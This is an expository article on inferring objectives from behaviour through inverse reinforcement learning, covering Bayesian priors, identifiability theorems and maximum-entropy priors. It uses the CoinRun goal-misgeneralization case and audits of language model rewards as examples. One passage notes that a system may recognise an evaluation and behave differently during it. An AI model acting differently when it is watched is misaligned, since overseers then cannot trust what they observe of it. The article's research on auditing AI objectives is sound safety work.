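# Priors over candidate AI objectives when behaviour cannot tell them apart

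## Inferring an objective from behaviour

An agent's objective is what an observer models the agent as trying to achieve. Two objectives can lead to the same behaviour in every situation observed so far but different behaviour in a new one. To predict what the agent will do in the new situation, the observer must weigh the objectives using something other than the observed behaviour. In Bayesian statistics, this is the prior, the probability that the observer gives each hypothesis before seeing the data.

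The problem comes up in two parts of AI research. Engineers who want a machine to help someone may try to infer what that person wants from the person's behaviour, while safety researchers try to infer what a trained AI system is pursuing from how it behaves. The same mathematics applies to both, but the evidence and the sensible priors differ a good deal.

### Rewards, policies and returns

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. A reward function, R, gives a number to each state, or to each state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or a probability for each action if the policy is random.

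Rewards add up over time, and later ones count for less. If the agent collects r₀ now, r₁ at the next step and so on, its discounted return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35. An optimal policy has the highest expected return of all policies. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. An action can have a high value and no immediate reward, as the first step of a long walk to somewhere good does.

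None of this requires the agent to have a reward function written down inside it. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the classical argument for describing agents as if they had one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy four consistency axioms behaves as if maximising the expected value of some function of outcomes. An agent with circular preferences, by contrast, will pay to trade around the circle and end up poorer. The theorem determines the function except for its zero point and scale, so an analyst may set the scale by convention, as the coin example below does.

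### From behaviour back to a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would account for it, whereas reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that does well on it. Ng and Russell began the machine-learning study of IRL in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Its abstract identifies the key difficulty, which is that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. Some differences between these reward functions are harmless. Doubling every reward, for instance, never changes which policy is best. But as Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, many other differences do change the best policy, perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never visited.

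Early methods picked one reward function from the set by some rule of thumb. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that a typical problem holds too little information for a single answer. Their illustration has an agent that keeps returning to one state, from which its chosen action leads at random back to the same state or on to either of two others. Perhaps the first state is the rewarding one. Perhaps one of the other two is, and the agent keeps coming back for another chance at it. Their remedy was to keep a probability for every candidate and update all of them with Bayes' rule:

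P(R | D) = P(D | R) × P(R) / Σ P(D | R′) × P(R′)

Here D is the observed behaviour and P(R) is the prior. The likelihood, P(D | R), is the probability of that behaviour if R is the objective. The sum is over the candidate set, which contains every objective with nonzero prior probability. The result, P(R | D), is the posterior.

The likelihood has to come from somewhere. A reward function alone does not determine how often an agent will slip, so the analyst needs a behavioural model, an assumed link from objectives to actions. The standard choice makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value:

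P(a | s, R) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, b))

with the sum over every action b available in that state. Researchers call this noisily rational or Boltzmann-rational choice, and *LESS is More* (2020) traces it to an axiom that the psychologist Luce proposed for human decisions. The coefficient β sets how reliable the agent is. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes it, β = 0 gives completely random choice, and as β grows without limit choice becomes perfectly optimal. In between, suppose an agent has two actions worth 1 and 0. At β = 2.2 it takes the better one about 90% of the time.

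*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) gives a short derivation of why the rule should be exponential, rather than any other rule that favours better actions. Its first step goes back to Luce. The derivation assumes that the odds of choosing a over b depend only on the difference between their values, and not on which other actions are available. The odds of a over c must equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c. The rule therefore has to turn a sum of differences into a product of odds, and among increasing functions only the exponential does that. The argument requires at least three actions.

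The formula's premise, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is also its main weakness. Suppose a commuter has two equally good routes to work and chooses each half the time. If a near-copy of one route is added, the formula gives each of the three a probability of one third, so the duplicated route and its copy together account for two thirds of the trips only because the route is listed twice. Rival models exist, and an analyst who picks the wrong one can infer the wrong objective from good data.

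Ramachandran and Amir multiply the probabilities of individual actions to get the likelihood of a whole record. This is valid only if the agent's policy stays the same throughout. The formula also requires knowing what the agent believes about the world, since Q depends on where the agent expects its actions to lead. Levine gives the example of a delivery drone whose map mislabels a highway as the delivery address. The drone sets the pizza down in traffic, and an observer who did not know about the map would infer a strange objective. In general, the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and beliefs about the world.

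### A person's objective and a machine's

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models how a machine can learn what a person wants as a game between a human and a robot. The human's reward function determines the reward of both players. The robot does not know this function at the start, and whatever the human does is evidence about it.

Demonstrations are only one kind of evidence. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats comparisons, physical corrections and even switching the robot off as noisily rational choices from a set of options. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so the robot should conclude that whatever it was about to do had a low reward.

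In one of their examples, a robot has to cross a room with a rug in it, and a person compares two paths to the goal, one over the rug and one around it. The person picks the path around. The robot learns something about the person's preferences regarding rugs but nothing about how much the person values the goal, because reward functions that differ only in the value they give the goal assign the same probability to this choice. These reward functions are observationally equivalent for that piece of data. Here the robot can ask for another comparison, though doing so uses up some of the person's patience.

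The developers of a trained AI system know the reward they chose for training, but that reward need not be the objective that best describes the system's behaviour outside training, particularly when the new setting differs from the training one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the intended objective, which is the training reward, from the behavioural objective, which is the one the agent appears to optimise. The paper writes the posterior over behavioural objectives in the form above, as likelihood times prior.

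In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) carry out that inference on language models. They train a model to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, and pair its outputs with those of the original model on the same prompts. They then treat the reward as unknown. The candidate rewards are weighted sums of text features, and the prior on the weights is a bell curve centred on zero, so no feature starts out more important than another. For the likelihood, they apply the noisily rational model to each pair, with the detoxified model's output as the preferred one. A wide posterior means that many reward functions still fit.

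The experimenters knew the right answer, so they could check the result against it. No such check is possible for a system whose objective is in doubt. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, state that no established method exists for reliably attributing goals to language model agents. In principle, experiments on behaviour can identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions, including optimal behaviour and perfect generalisation to new environments. Arghal, Chen and colleagues doubt that language model agents meet these assumptions.

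In one experiment, a language model agent had to navigate small grids to a goal square, and some grids contained a key that opened nothing. The agent reached the goal in nearly every run, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. An observer could treat those moves as noise or give keys a small weight in the inferred objective. A noisily rational model that rewards only reaching the goal does not explain why the errors favoured the key.

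*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the assumptions behind IRL fail when a system can recognise an evaluation and behave differently during it, a further complication with no real counterpart in the rug example.

### The coin and the edge

CoinRun is a simple platform game that machine-learning researchers built to test how well trained agents cope with new levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the character starting at the far left and the coin sitting at the far right, with obstacles in between and a reward only for collecting the coin. Langosco and colleagues later trained agents in levels of this kind, then moved the coin and found that the agents mostly ran past it to the end of the level. A simplified version of their set-up makes a good worked example of inferring what a trained AI pursues. The same calculations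 would apply to a robot watching a human player to learn what the player cares about.

Let the candidate reward functions have two parts, a weight w(coin) for reaching the coin and a weight w(edge) for reaching the right edge. In every training level the coin lies at the edge, so the agent reaches both at the same step or neither. If it gets there after T steps, its return is

γᵀ × (w(coin) + w(edge))

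and the weights appear only as a sum. Fix the scale by saying that finishing a training level is worth 1 before discounting. An observer can then learn from the training levels that the weights sum to 1, and nothing else about them. All the weight could be on the coin. It could all be on the edge, or split evenly. It could even be 3 on the coin and −2 on the edge, which describes an agent that loves coins and dislikes edges and puts up with one for the sake of the other.

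Start with just two candidates. The coin objective has weights 1 and 0, the edge objective 0 and 1, and each gets a prior of 0.5. To keep the arithmetic short, ignore discounting and treat a level as one choice between an option worth 1 and an option worth 0, with β = 2.2. In a training level the options are to finish or to give up. Both objectives give finishing a probability of 0.9, and after the agent finishes, the posterior for the edge objective is

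(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.5

More data of this kind will never change the posterior. If the agent succeeds on a thousand levels, the likelihood under each objective becomes 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰ instead of 0.9, and the two likelihoods still cancel. Occasional failures don't help either, because both objectives also give failure the same probability.

Now move the coin away from the edge, in a level where the agent has time to reach one or the other but not both. The agent passes the coin and runs to the edge. Under the edge objective this behaviour has probability 0.9, and under the coin objective, where it counts as a mistake, 0.1. The posterior for the edge objective becomes

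(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

A single level has done what a thousand could not. In terms of odds, it multiplied the odds of edge against coin by nine, and it would do so whatever the odds were beforehand. Where the observer ends up still depends on where the observer began:

| Prior for the edge objective | After 1,000 training levels | After one moved-coin level | After two, same behaviour |
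|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.45 |

The second column poses a problem for anyone who must decide about deployment before seeing a moved coin. An observer with a prior of 0.5 predicts a 50% chance that the agent will run past the coin. One with a prior of 0.01 predicts about 11%, nearly all of it from the chance that an agent that does pursue coins will slip. Both observers have watched the same thousand levels and applied Bayes' rule correctly.

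### What a prior has to supply

Setting a prior over objectives requires first choosing which objectives to include. Langosco and colleagues observe that an agent heading for a tall, left-facing wall would also explain the behaviour they saw in CoinRun, because there is a wall at the end of the level. If the wall stays in place when the coin moves, the agent's behaviour still can't show whether it is seeking the wall or the edge of the level. Leaving the wall out of the candidate set amounts to giving it a prior probability of zero, which no evidence can raise under Bayes' rule. Gleave and Toyer likewise note that Bayesian IRL gives probability to every compatible reward function only if the prior did.

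Adding a candidate objective also changes the posterior probabilities of the existing ones. Suppose a third objective splits its weight evenly between coin and edge, and each of the three candidates has a prior of one third. An agent with this objective is indifferent when the coin moves, so it runs to the edge with probability 0.5. After the same observation, the posterior for the edge objective is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.6, down from 0.9 with two candidates.

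When candidate objectives predict the observed behaviour equally well, an observer needs some other reason for the probability they give each one. Equal probabilities need a reason too. If one observer gives an objective a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.01, the behaviour cannot settle their disagreement, so they can only compare reasons. For a person's objective, a reason might come from what other people in similar situations have turned out to want. For a trained system, it might come from knowledge of which objectives training tends to produce, which developers do not gain just by writing the training reward.

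## Which objectives behaviour cannot separate

Some pairs of objectives would produce the same behaviour in any environment, so choosing between them has no practical effect. A prior is called for only when two objectives produce the same behaviour in the environments observed so far but could differ in others. The theorems that distinguish these two cases are about reward functions in general, so they apply to a person's objective as well as a trained system's. Most of them assume that the observer has unlimited data and knows how the environment works.

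### Rewards that differ only on paper

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every state's reward, leaves an optimal agent's behaviour unchanged. Amin and Singh compare this to counting money in dollars or in cents in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) for four states describe the same incentives as (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). If rewards depend only on the state, these are the only changes that preserve optimal behaviour in every environment.

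Adding a constant to every reward is sure to leave the agent's best behaviour unchanged only if the agent cannot affect how long it goes on collecting that constant. In a game that ends when the agent reaches the coin, for example, an extra reward of 1 per step gives the agent a reason to delay. For a noisily rational agent, doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, which is that the agent makes fewer mistakes. An observer who knows β can therefore work out the scale of the rewards from the error rate, but one who doesn't cannot tell whether mistakes are rare because the rewards are large or because β is high.

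Added constants belong to a larger family of changes called potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential, with zero for states where the episode ends. Then replace the reward for moving from s to s′ with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In effect, the agent receives a state's potential on arriving and pays it back on leaving. Along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, … the added terms are

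(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

because each later potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and whatever is left at the far end shrinks to zero. Every policy's return from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. The value Q(s, a) falls by Φ(s) for every action a, so the noisily rational choice probabilities don't change either.

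Suppose an agent moves along a row of three cells with γ = 0.9 and gets a reward of 1 for entering the third cell, where the episode ends. Give the middle cell a potential of 1 and the other two a potential of 0. The shaped reward is then 0.9 for entering the middle cell from the first, −1 for going back, and 0 for reaching the goal. Walking straight from the first cell to the goal still has a return of 0.9. Stepping into the middle cell and back has a return of 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, so the agent gains nothing by repeating that loop. Anyone who read the shaped reward as a list of what the agent wants would conclude that it cares about the middle cell and not the goal.

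Shaping does not change which behaviour is optimal in any environment, as long as the discount factor stays the same and the reward depends on where each move actually led. It can change the optimal behaviour if the observer records the reward by state and action only. The shaped reward then includes 0.9 for pressing "right" in the first cell, even if the move is blocked. Suppose a wall is added between the first and middle cells, and "left" now leads around to the goal. An agent with the original reward goes left, but an agent with the recorded reward pushes against the wall forever, earning 0.9 at every step for a discounted return of 9.

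### Rewards that part ways in a new environment

Suppose a commuter boards a bus that goes to the market or the library with equal probability. The decision to board depends only on the average value of the two destinations, so a value of 1 for each destination predicts the same behaviour as 3 for the market and −1 for the library. If the bus company drops the market stop, a commuter with the second set of values will no longer board.

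Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that, for any true reward, training environment and deployment environment, there is another reward with the same average for every action in training. Wherever the transition probabilities in deployment differ even slightly from those in training, this other reward can be chosen to have any averages. The result requires rewards that depend on the state an action leads to, as the commuter's do.

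Behaviour constrains the reward even less in states that the agent never visits. It puts no limit on the reward in states the agent cannot reach, and avoiding a reachable state is only some evidence about the reward there. Someone who walks past a café every morning evidently doesn't think it worth the stop, but might find it mildly pleasant or loathe it. A noisily rational agent eventually tries every action, so unlimited data would leave this ambiguity only in unreachable states. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to continuous states and actions, where the remaining ambiguity consists of shaping and of changes to the reward in places that the agent has zero probability of visiting. Real records are finite, however. At β = 2.2, an agent takes an action worth 5 less than the best one about once in 60,000 choices, so a record of a thousand choices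 will probably not include it.

Behaviour also cannot separate features that always occur together. The coin and the edge always occurred together in the training levels, so behaviour there revealed only the sum of their weights. The same can happen in an audit of a language model. If the less toxic output in every pair in the data were also the shorter one, no analysis of those pairs could separate a dislike of toxicity from a dislike of length.

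Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of unidentifiability. Representational unidentifiability covers the harmless differences of scale and constant, and experimental unidentifiability covers differences that another environment could expose. Their example is an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value a square y, though less, and pass through y whenever that adds no steps. Moving the walls can show that the agent values y. Another arrangement shows that it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

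### How much each kind of data leaves open

Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal, for rewards that depend only on the state. In Amin and Singh's restatement, the policy π is optimal for the reward R if and only if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R is a list with one reward per state, P_π is the table of transition probabilities under the policy, P_a is the table for always taking action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the expected return from each state under the policy. Each inequality therefore requires the observed action to lead, on average, to states at least as good as those action a would lead to. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies the inequalities, because it makes all actions equally good. Under a noisily rational model, zero reward predicts random choices, so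 non-random behaviour would quickly rule it out.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an agent that maximises its reward plus λ times the entropy of its own choices, a measure of how random they are. The result is an exponential choice rule much like the noisily rational one, with 1/λ in the place of β. If the observer knows the policy exactly, the compatible rewards are all those of the form

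f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where T gives the transition probabilities, the sum runs over next states, and v is any function of the state. Whichever v the observer picks turns out to be the agent's value function under that reward. The terms in v amount to shaping with potential −v, averaged over where the action leads.

Counting the unknowns shows why the freedom is exactly this large. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 rewards to find, but the policy gives only 300 independent numbers because the four probabilities in each state must sum to 1. That leaves 100 free numbers, one per state. Behaviour does not distinguish how much the agent likes being in a state from how much it likes where it can go next. Observing the same agent in a second environment, or with a second discount factor, gives another 300 numbers. Cao and colleagues prove that a second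 discount factor, or a sufficiently different environment, determines the reward up to an added constant.

In some environments, a single policy is enough to identify the reward. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues study how identifiability depends on the structure of the environment in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), and Cao and colleagues generalise their results for rewards that do not depend on the action. For example, if an agent on a chessboard must move one square at every turn, never diagonally, it alternates between black and white squares whatever it does. It would therefore act the same whether or not it liked white squares. If it may also stand still, an agent that likes white squares will stay on them longer.

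Skalse and colleagues ask the same question about several kinds of data, in a fixed environment and with rewards that may depend on the next state. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Ng and Russell, and later Cao and colleagues, did not allow that dependence, so their analyses could not include ambiguities like the commuter's.

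| Unlimited data of this kind | What stays undecided |
|---|---|
| The full set of optimal policies | Every change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| A noisily rational policy | Shaping, and shifts of reward between an action's possible outcomes |
| Records of behaviour under that policy | The same, and all rewards in unreachable places |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at every starting state, and all rewards in unreachable places |
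| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Only rewards for transitions that cannot happen |

Comparisons of fragments separate objectives so well because one fragment can be a single step and the other empty. Errors also help, because their rate indicates how much better one path is than another, as when a person chooses it 90% of the time. If the person never errs, their choices show only which path is better. Inferring the size of the difference works only if people make mistakes at exactly the rates that the behavioural model assumes.

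Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the inferred reward is used for. Skalse and colleagues check whether all the rewards that the data cannot distinguish give the same answer to the question at hand. Most of these kinds of data are enough to determine how to act optimally in the same environment, but they may not be enough in a different one.

### Why more data leave the undecided part alone

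When the question does depend on something the data leave open, the prior takes over, and the way it does so follows directly from Bayes' rule. Divide the objective into two parts, a and b, and suppose that the likelihood depends on a alone, so that p(D | a, b) = p(D | a). Writing the prior as p(a) p(b | a) gives

p(a, b | D) = p(D | a) p(a) p(b | a) / p(D) = p(a | D) p(b | a)

The data change the probabilities for a but leave the distribution of b given a unchanged. If the prior treats a and b as independent, the observer's beliefs about b stay the same, however long the record. If the prior links them, learning about a shifts beliefs about b by an amount the prior determines.

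Consider a household robot that learns how much a person minds mud on the rug but has never seen the person deal with mud on the sofa. Let the two weights have Gaussian priors with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r. Once the robot knows the rug weight, its distribution for the sofa weight has

mean = r × w(rug), variance = 1 − r²

If the robot knows that the rug weight is 2, and the correlation r is 0.8, it expects a sofa weight of 1.6, with a standard deviation of 0.6. If r is 0, it expects 0, with a standard deviation of 1, as it did before it saw anything. If it has only noisy evidence about the rug, its expected sofa weight is still r times its expected rug weight. When r is 0.8, more evidence about the rug can't bring the standard deviation below 0.6 or show whether 0.8 was the right correlation. The correlation has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from how other people treat their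 rugs and sofas.

For the trained agent in the coin example, a is the sum of the coin and edge weights and b is the difference between them. If the prior treats the weights as independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, the sum and difference are independent. An observer who learns that the sum is 1 then still expects a difference of 0, and so expects each weight to be 0.5. If the coin weight instead has variance 4 and the edge weight still has variance 1, the same sum leads the observer to expect a coin weight of 0.8 and an edge weight of 0.2.

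*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from the formula for all rewards compatible with the observed behaviour and uses priors to select among them. These priors favour rewards that are mostly zero or that have a simple matrix structure.

### What breaks a tie

The observer can learn about b from behaviour only if the probability of the data depends on b. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can design environments freely can find the whole reward function, up to scale and an additive constant. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs of states. For every other state, the agent chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that ends in the worst state with probability α and in the best one otherwise. If the agent is indifferent at α = 0.3, the state is worth 0.7 on a scale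 from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A binary search finds this indifference point for all states at once, so each additional environment halves the error.

Real experimenters have fewer options. Amin and Singh also ran simulations in which the learner could only place walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, the learner's estimate of the reward was off by more than 5 on at least one square, even under the best of the many combinations of maze and settings they tried. They also tried choosing a series of mazes, each expected to eliminate as much as possible of the remaining set of reward functions. To measure how much a maze eliminates, they need a weighting over reward functions, and they note that any prior can serve as one. So a prior can influence which experiment an observer runs, even when the experiment is meant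 to reduce reliance on the prior.

It may be easy to build a new test level for a trained system. A person's circumstances are harder to change, but the person can answer questions. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two kinds of data narrows down the reward further than either does alone, whenever each rules out rewards that the other allows. But most kinds of data leave similar ambiguities in a fixed environment, which is a reason to look for a second environment before a second type of question.

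Observing several people can help if they share an objective but differ in some known way. Two experts with different discount factors provide the kind of data that Cao and colleagues require, but the observer may not know the discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) reports a search over possible discount factors in several small environments. In general, only the true values allowed any reward to reproduce all the experts' policies. But when the toy environment had just two experts, every pair of discount factors had its own reward, unique up to a constant, that reproduced both policies perfectly. About 40% of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks. An observer who assumed the wrong pair would get a single answer and could not tell from the data that it was wrong.

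More recently, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, infer a detoxified language model's reward from the same kind of before-and-after pairs as *The Alignment Auditor*. Their method, Failure-Aware IRL, requires a clearer preference on the inferred reward's failures, which are the pairs it ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. They claim that this shrinks the set of possible rewards and so reduces non-identifiability.

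The set of rewards shrinks, but the proof does not establish that the ambiguity does. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features and scores every preferred output at least 1 point above its partner. If the method requires 2 points on the failures, doubling all the weights meets the requirement and ranks every possible output as before. The size of the margin is arbitrary for this reason, as the paper's appendix notes. A second version of the method replaces the margin with a penalty. According to its proof, fewer rewards stay below a fixed penalty once the penalties on failures go up, but doubling every penalty would also reduce that number. Neither version adds an observation, so a feature that never differs within a pair remains as undecided as before.

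The experiments support this, because the inferred reward moved closer to the true one only when toxicity labels supplied evidence that the pairs lacked. Patel and colleagues measure the distance between the two rewards after removing differences of scale and constant. On a model with 410 million parameters, the two standard methods score 0.686 and 0.709, where lower is better. Failure-Aware IRL scores 0.669 and 0.628 when the labels identify the failures, but 0.850 and 0.822 when it has to find them itself. Patel and colleagues nevertheless write that the version without labels has the lowest error. They also claim less variation between runs, but the spread they report is larger for all four new variants. The method does have practical benefits. Its inferred reward classifies toxic text better, and retraining with it cut the toxicity rate to about 6%, against 9% with a standard method.

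### Limits on behaviour without a prior

An observer with no further data and no defensible prior can still ask what the agent might do under every hypothesis that fits. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) take this approach to trained AI systems in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. In their main results, the observer knows the system's objective but not its world model, meaning its beliefs about what causes what. They assume that the system chooses whatever it believes will maximise expected utility. They also assume that it is grounded, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision match the actual effects in the training environment. This second assumption might be reasonable for systems trained by trial and error.

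Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Each patient has a blood-pressure indicator, Z, which is 1 for 40% of patients, and an outcome that is either good or bad. All patients with Z = 1 do well under treatment 1, and half of them do well under treatment 0. The AI has all this information. The developers now want to use it for patients taking a second drug that always sets Z to 1. Which treatment will it prefer?

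For the 40% who would have had Z = 1 anyway, the drug changes nothing. They contribute 0.4 to the success rate of treatment 1 and 0.2 to that of treatment 0. The other 60% are now in a condition that the AI never saw them in, and it may believe anything about them, from all doing well to none. It could therefore expect treatment 1 to succeed at any rate from 0.4 to 1, and treatment 0 at any rate from 0.2 to 0.8. The advantage it sees in treatment 1 lies somewhere between

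0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8

Bellot and colleagues describe two world models that agree on everything in training. Under the new drug, the first model has treatment 1 succeeding 80% of the time and treatment 0 succeeding 20%. The second has treatment 1 succeeding 40% of the time and treatment 0 succeeding 80%. The AI could hold either model, so the developers cannot tell which treatment it would choose.

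The range is narrower if the new condition was more common in training. If 90% of patients had Z = 1 in training, with the same success rates among them, the AI would expect at least 0.9 from treatment 1 and at most 0.55 from treatment 0. The developers could then be certain of its choice, as they could for any share above two thirds. Grounding in several environments also narrows the range. If the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, its past behaviour rules out nothing.

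Such limits hold under any prior, so they are useful for ruling out a dangerous action. They do not give the probability of an action that remains possible. To estimate how likely the AI is to choose treatment 0, a developer needs a prior over world models as well as the range from −0.4 to 0.8.

Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions. If the AI's beliefs may differ from the true probabilities by up to 0.1 in total variation, a standard distance between distributions, the lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 falls from −0.4 to −0.55. They then let the AI pursue its own notion of health instead of the measured outcome, so the observer no longer knows its objective. If at least 90% of patients who are healthy by the measurement are also healthy by the AI's notion, they can guarantee only that the advantage is at least −0.64. Without any assumption connecting the AI's notion to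 the measured outcome, the bound is −1, the lowest possible value, so the observed behaviour rules out nothing.

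## Maximum-entropy priors over rewards

Under the principle of indifference, which goes back to Laplace, an observer with no reason to rank the candidate objectives gives each the same probability. The principle does not cover an observer who knows something relevant, such as the typical size of rewards in similar problems. In 1957 the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed a more general rule, which Abbas (2006) describes in *Maximum Entropy Utility* as an extension of Laplace's principle. The observer expresses what they know as constraints on the probability distribution, then chooses the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that satisfy the constraints. The rule requires only a set of candidates and some constraints, so it applies equally to a person's objective and a trained system's.

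The entropy of a distribution over candidates with probabilities p₁, p₂, … is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Using natural logarithms, two candidates at 0.5 each have an entropy of 0.69. The entropy falls to 0.33 when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and to 0 when one candidate is certain. The formula comes from Claude Shannon, and Abbas lists the axioms that lead to it. Under these axioms, the measure should rise with the number of candidates when all are equally likely, change smoothly with the probabilities, and give the same answer whether one calculates it all at once or group by group.

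### What each constraint leads to

Suppose the observer knows only that some feature f of the candidates has an average value of F. The standard way to maximise entropy under this constraint is to introduce multipliers λ and μ and look for the stationary point of

−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ − λ(Σ pᵢfᵢ − F) − μ(Σ pᵢ − 1)

Setting the derivative with respect to each pᵢ to zero gives −log pᵢ − 1 − λfᵢ − μ = 0, and therefore

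pᵢ = exp(−λfᵢ) / Z

Here Z makes the probabilities sum to 1, and λ takes whatever value gives the required average. Entropy is strictly concave, so there is only one maximum.

As an example, take three candidate objectives for a trained agent with complexities of 1, 2 and 3, and suppose that the average complexity has to be 1.5. With x = exp(−λ), the probabilities are in the ratio 1 : x : x². The constraint becomes

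(1 + 2x + 3x²) / (1 + x + x²) = 1.5

which simplifies to 3x² + x − 1 = 0. The positive solution is x ≈ 0.434, and the three probabilities are about 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116.

Other distributions have the same average, such as probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, or 0.75, 0 and 0.25. Their entropies are 0.69 and 0.56, compared with 0.90 for the maximum-entropy solution, and each assigns zero probability to a candidate that the observer had no grounds for ruling out. But the preference for simpler objectives comes entirely from the required average of 1.5, which Jaynes's principle does not supply. If the required average were 2, the same procedure would give a uniform prior, and at 2.5 it would favour the most complex candidate.

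For a reward r that can take any real value, the derivation is the same with an integral in place of the sum. Fixing the mean and variance means fixing the averages of r and r², so the exponent is quadratic in r and the distribution is Gaussian. Fixing the average of |r| instead gives the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero.

| What the observer fixes | Maximum-entropy prior |
|---|---|
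| A list of n candidates | 1/n for each |
| A reward between −M and M | 1/(2M) throughout |
| Mean m and variance σ² | exp(−(r − m)²/2σ²) / √(2πσ²) |
| Mean absolute value b | exp(−\|r\|/b) / 2b |
| Average of a feature f | exp(−λf) / Z |

If rewards have no bound and no fixed average, there is no maximum-entropy prior, because a uniform distribution over a wider interval always has more entropy. For continuous rewards, the prior also depends on the scale the observer uses, since a uniform density over a reward is not uniform over its cube.

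Almost any prior is a maximum-entropy prior under some constraint. To get a given density p, the analyst need only fix the average of log p. Calling a prior "maximum entropy" is therefore uninformative unless the analyst also states and justifies the constraints.

### Why the rewards come out independent

A reward function gives a number to every state, so a prior over reward functions is a joint distribution over many numbers. Suppose the constraints fix the distribution of each state's reward separately and say nothing about how the rewards are related. For two states with rewards x and y, the joint entropy is

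H(x, y) = H(x) + H(y) − I(x; y)

where I, the mutual information, is the average of log[p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y))]. Since log t is never more than t − 1,

−I ≤ Σ p(x, y) × [p(x)p(y)/p(x, y) − 1] ≤ 0

The mutual information is therefore never negative, and it is zero only if x and y are independent. The joint distribution with the greatest entropy is the product of the separate distributions. If the constraints are also the same for every state, the rewards are identically distributed.

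This independence limits what the household robot can infer about the sofa from knowing how much a person minds mud on the rug. For two Gaussian weights with fixed variances, a correlation of r lowers the joint entropy by −½ log(1 − r²), or about 0.51 nats when r is 0.8. If no constraint links the two weights, a maximum-entropy prior therefore sets r to zero, and the robot learns nothing about sofas from rugs, even though nobody has observed that the two are unrelated.

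### Ramachandran and Amir's choices

Ramachandran and Amir use the maximum-entropy principle to set a prior over rewards. When no other information is available, they treat the rewards in different states as independent and identically distributed, then choose the distribution to suit the problem. The expert whose reward they infer could be a person or an artificial agent.

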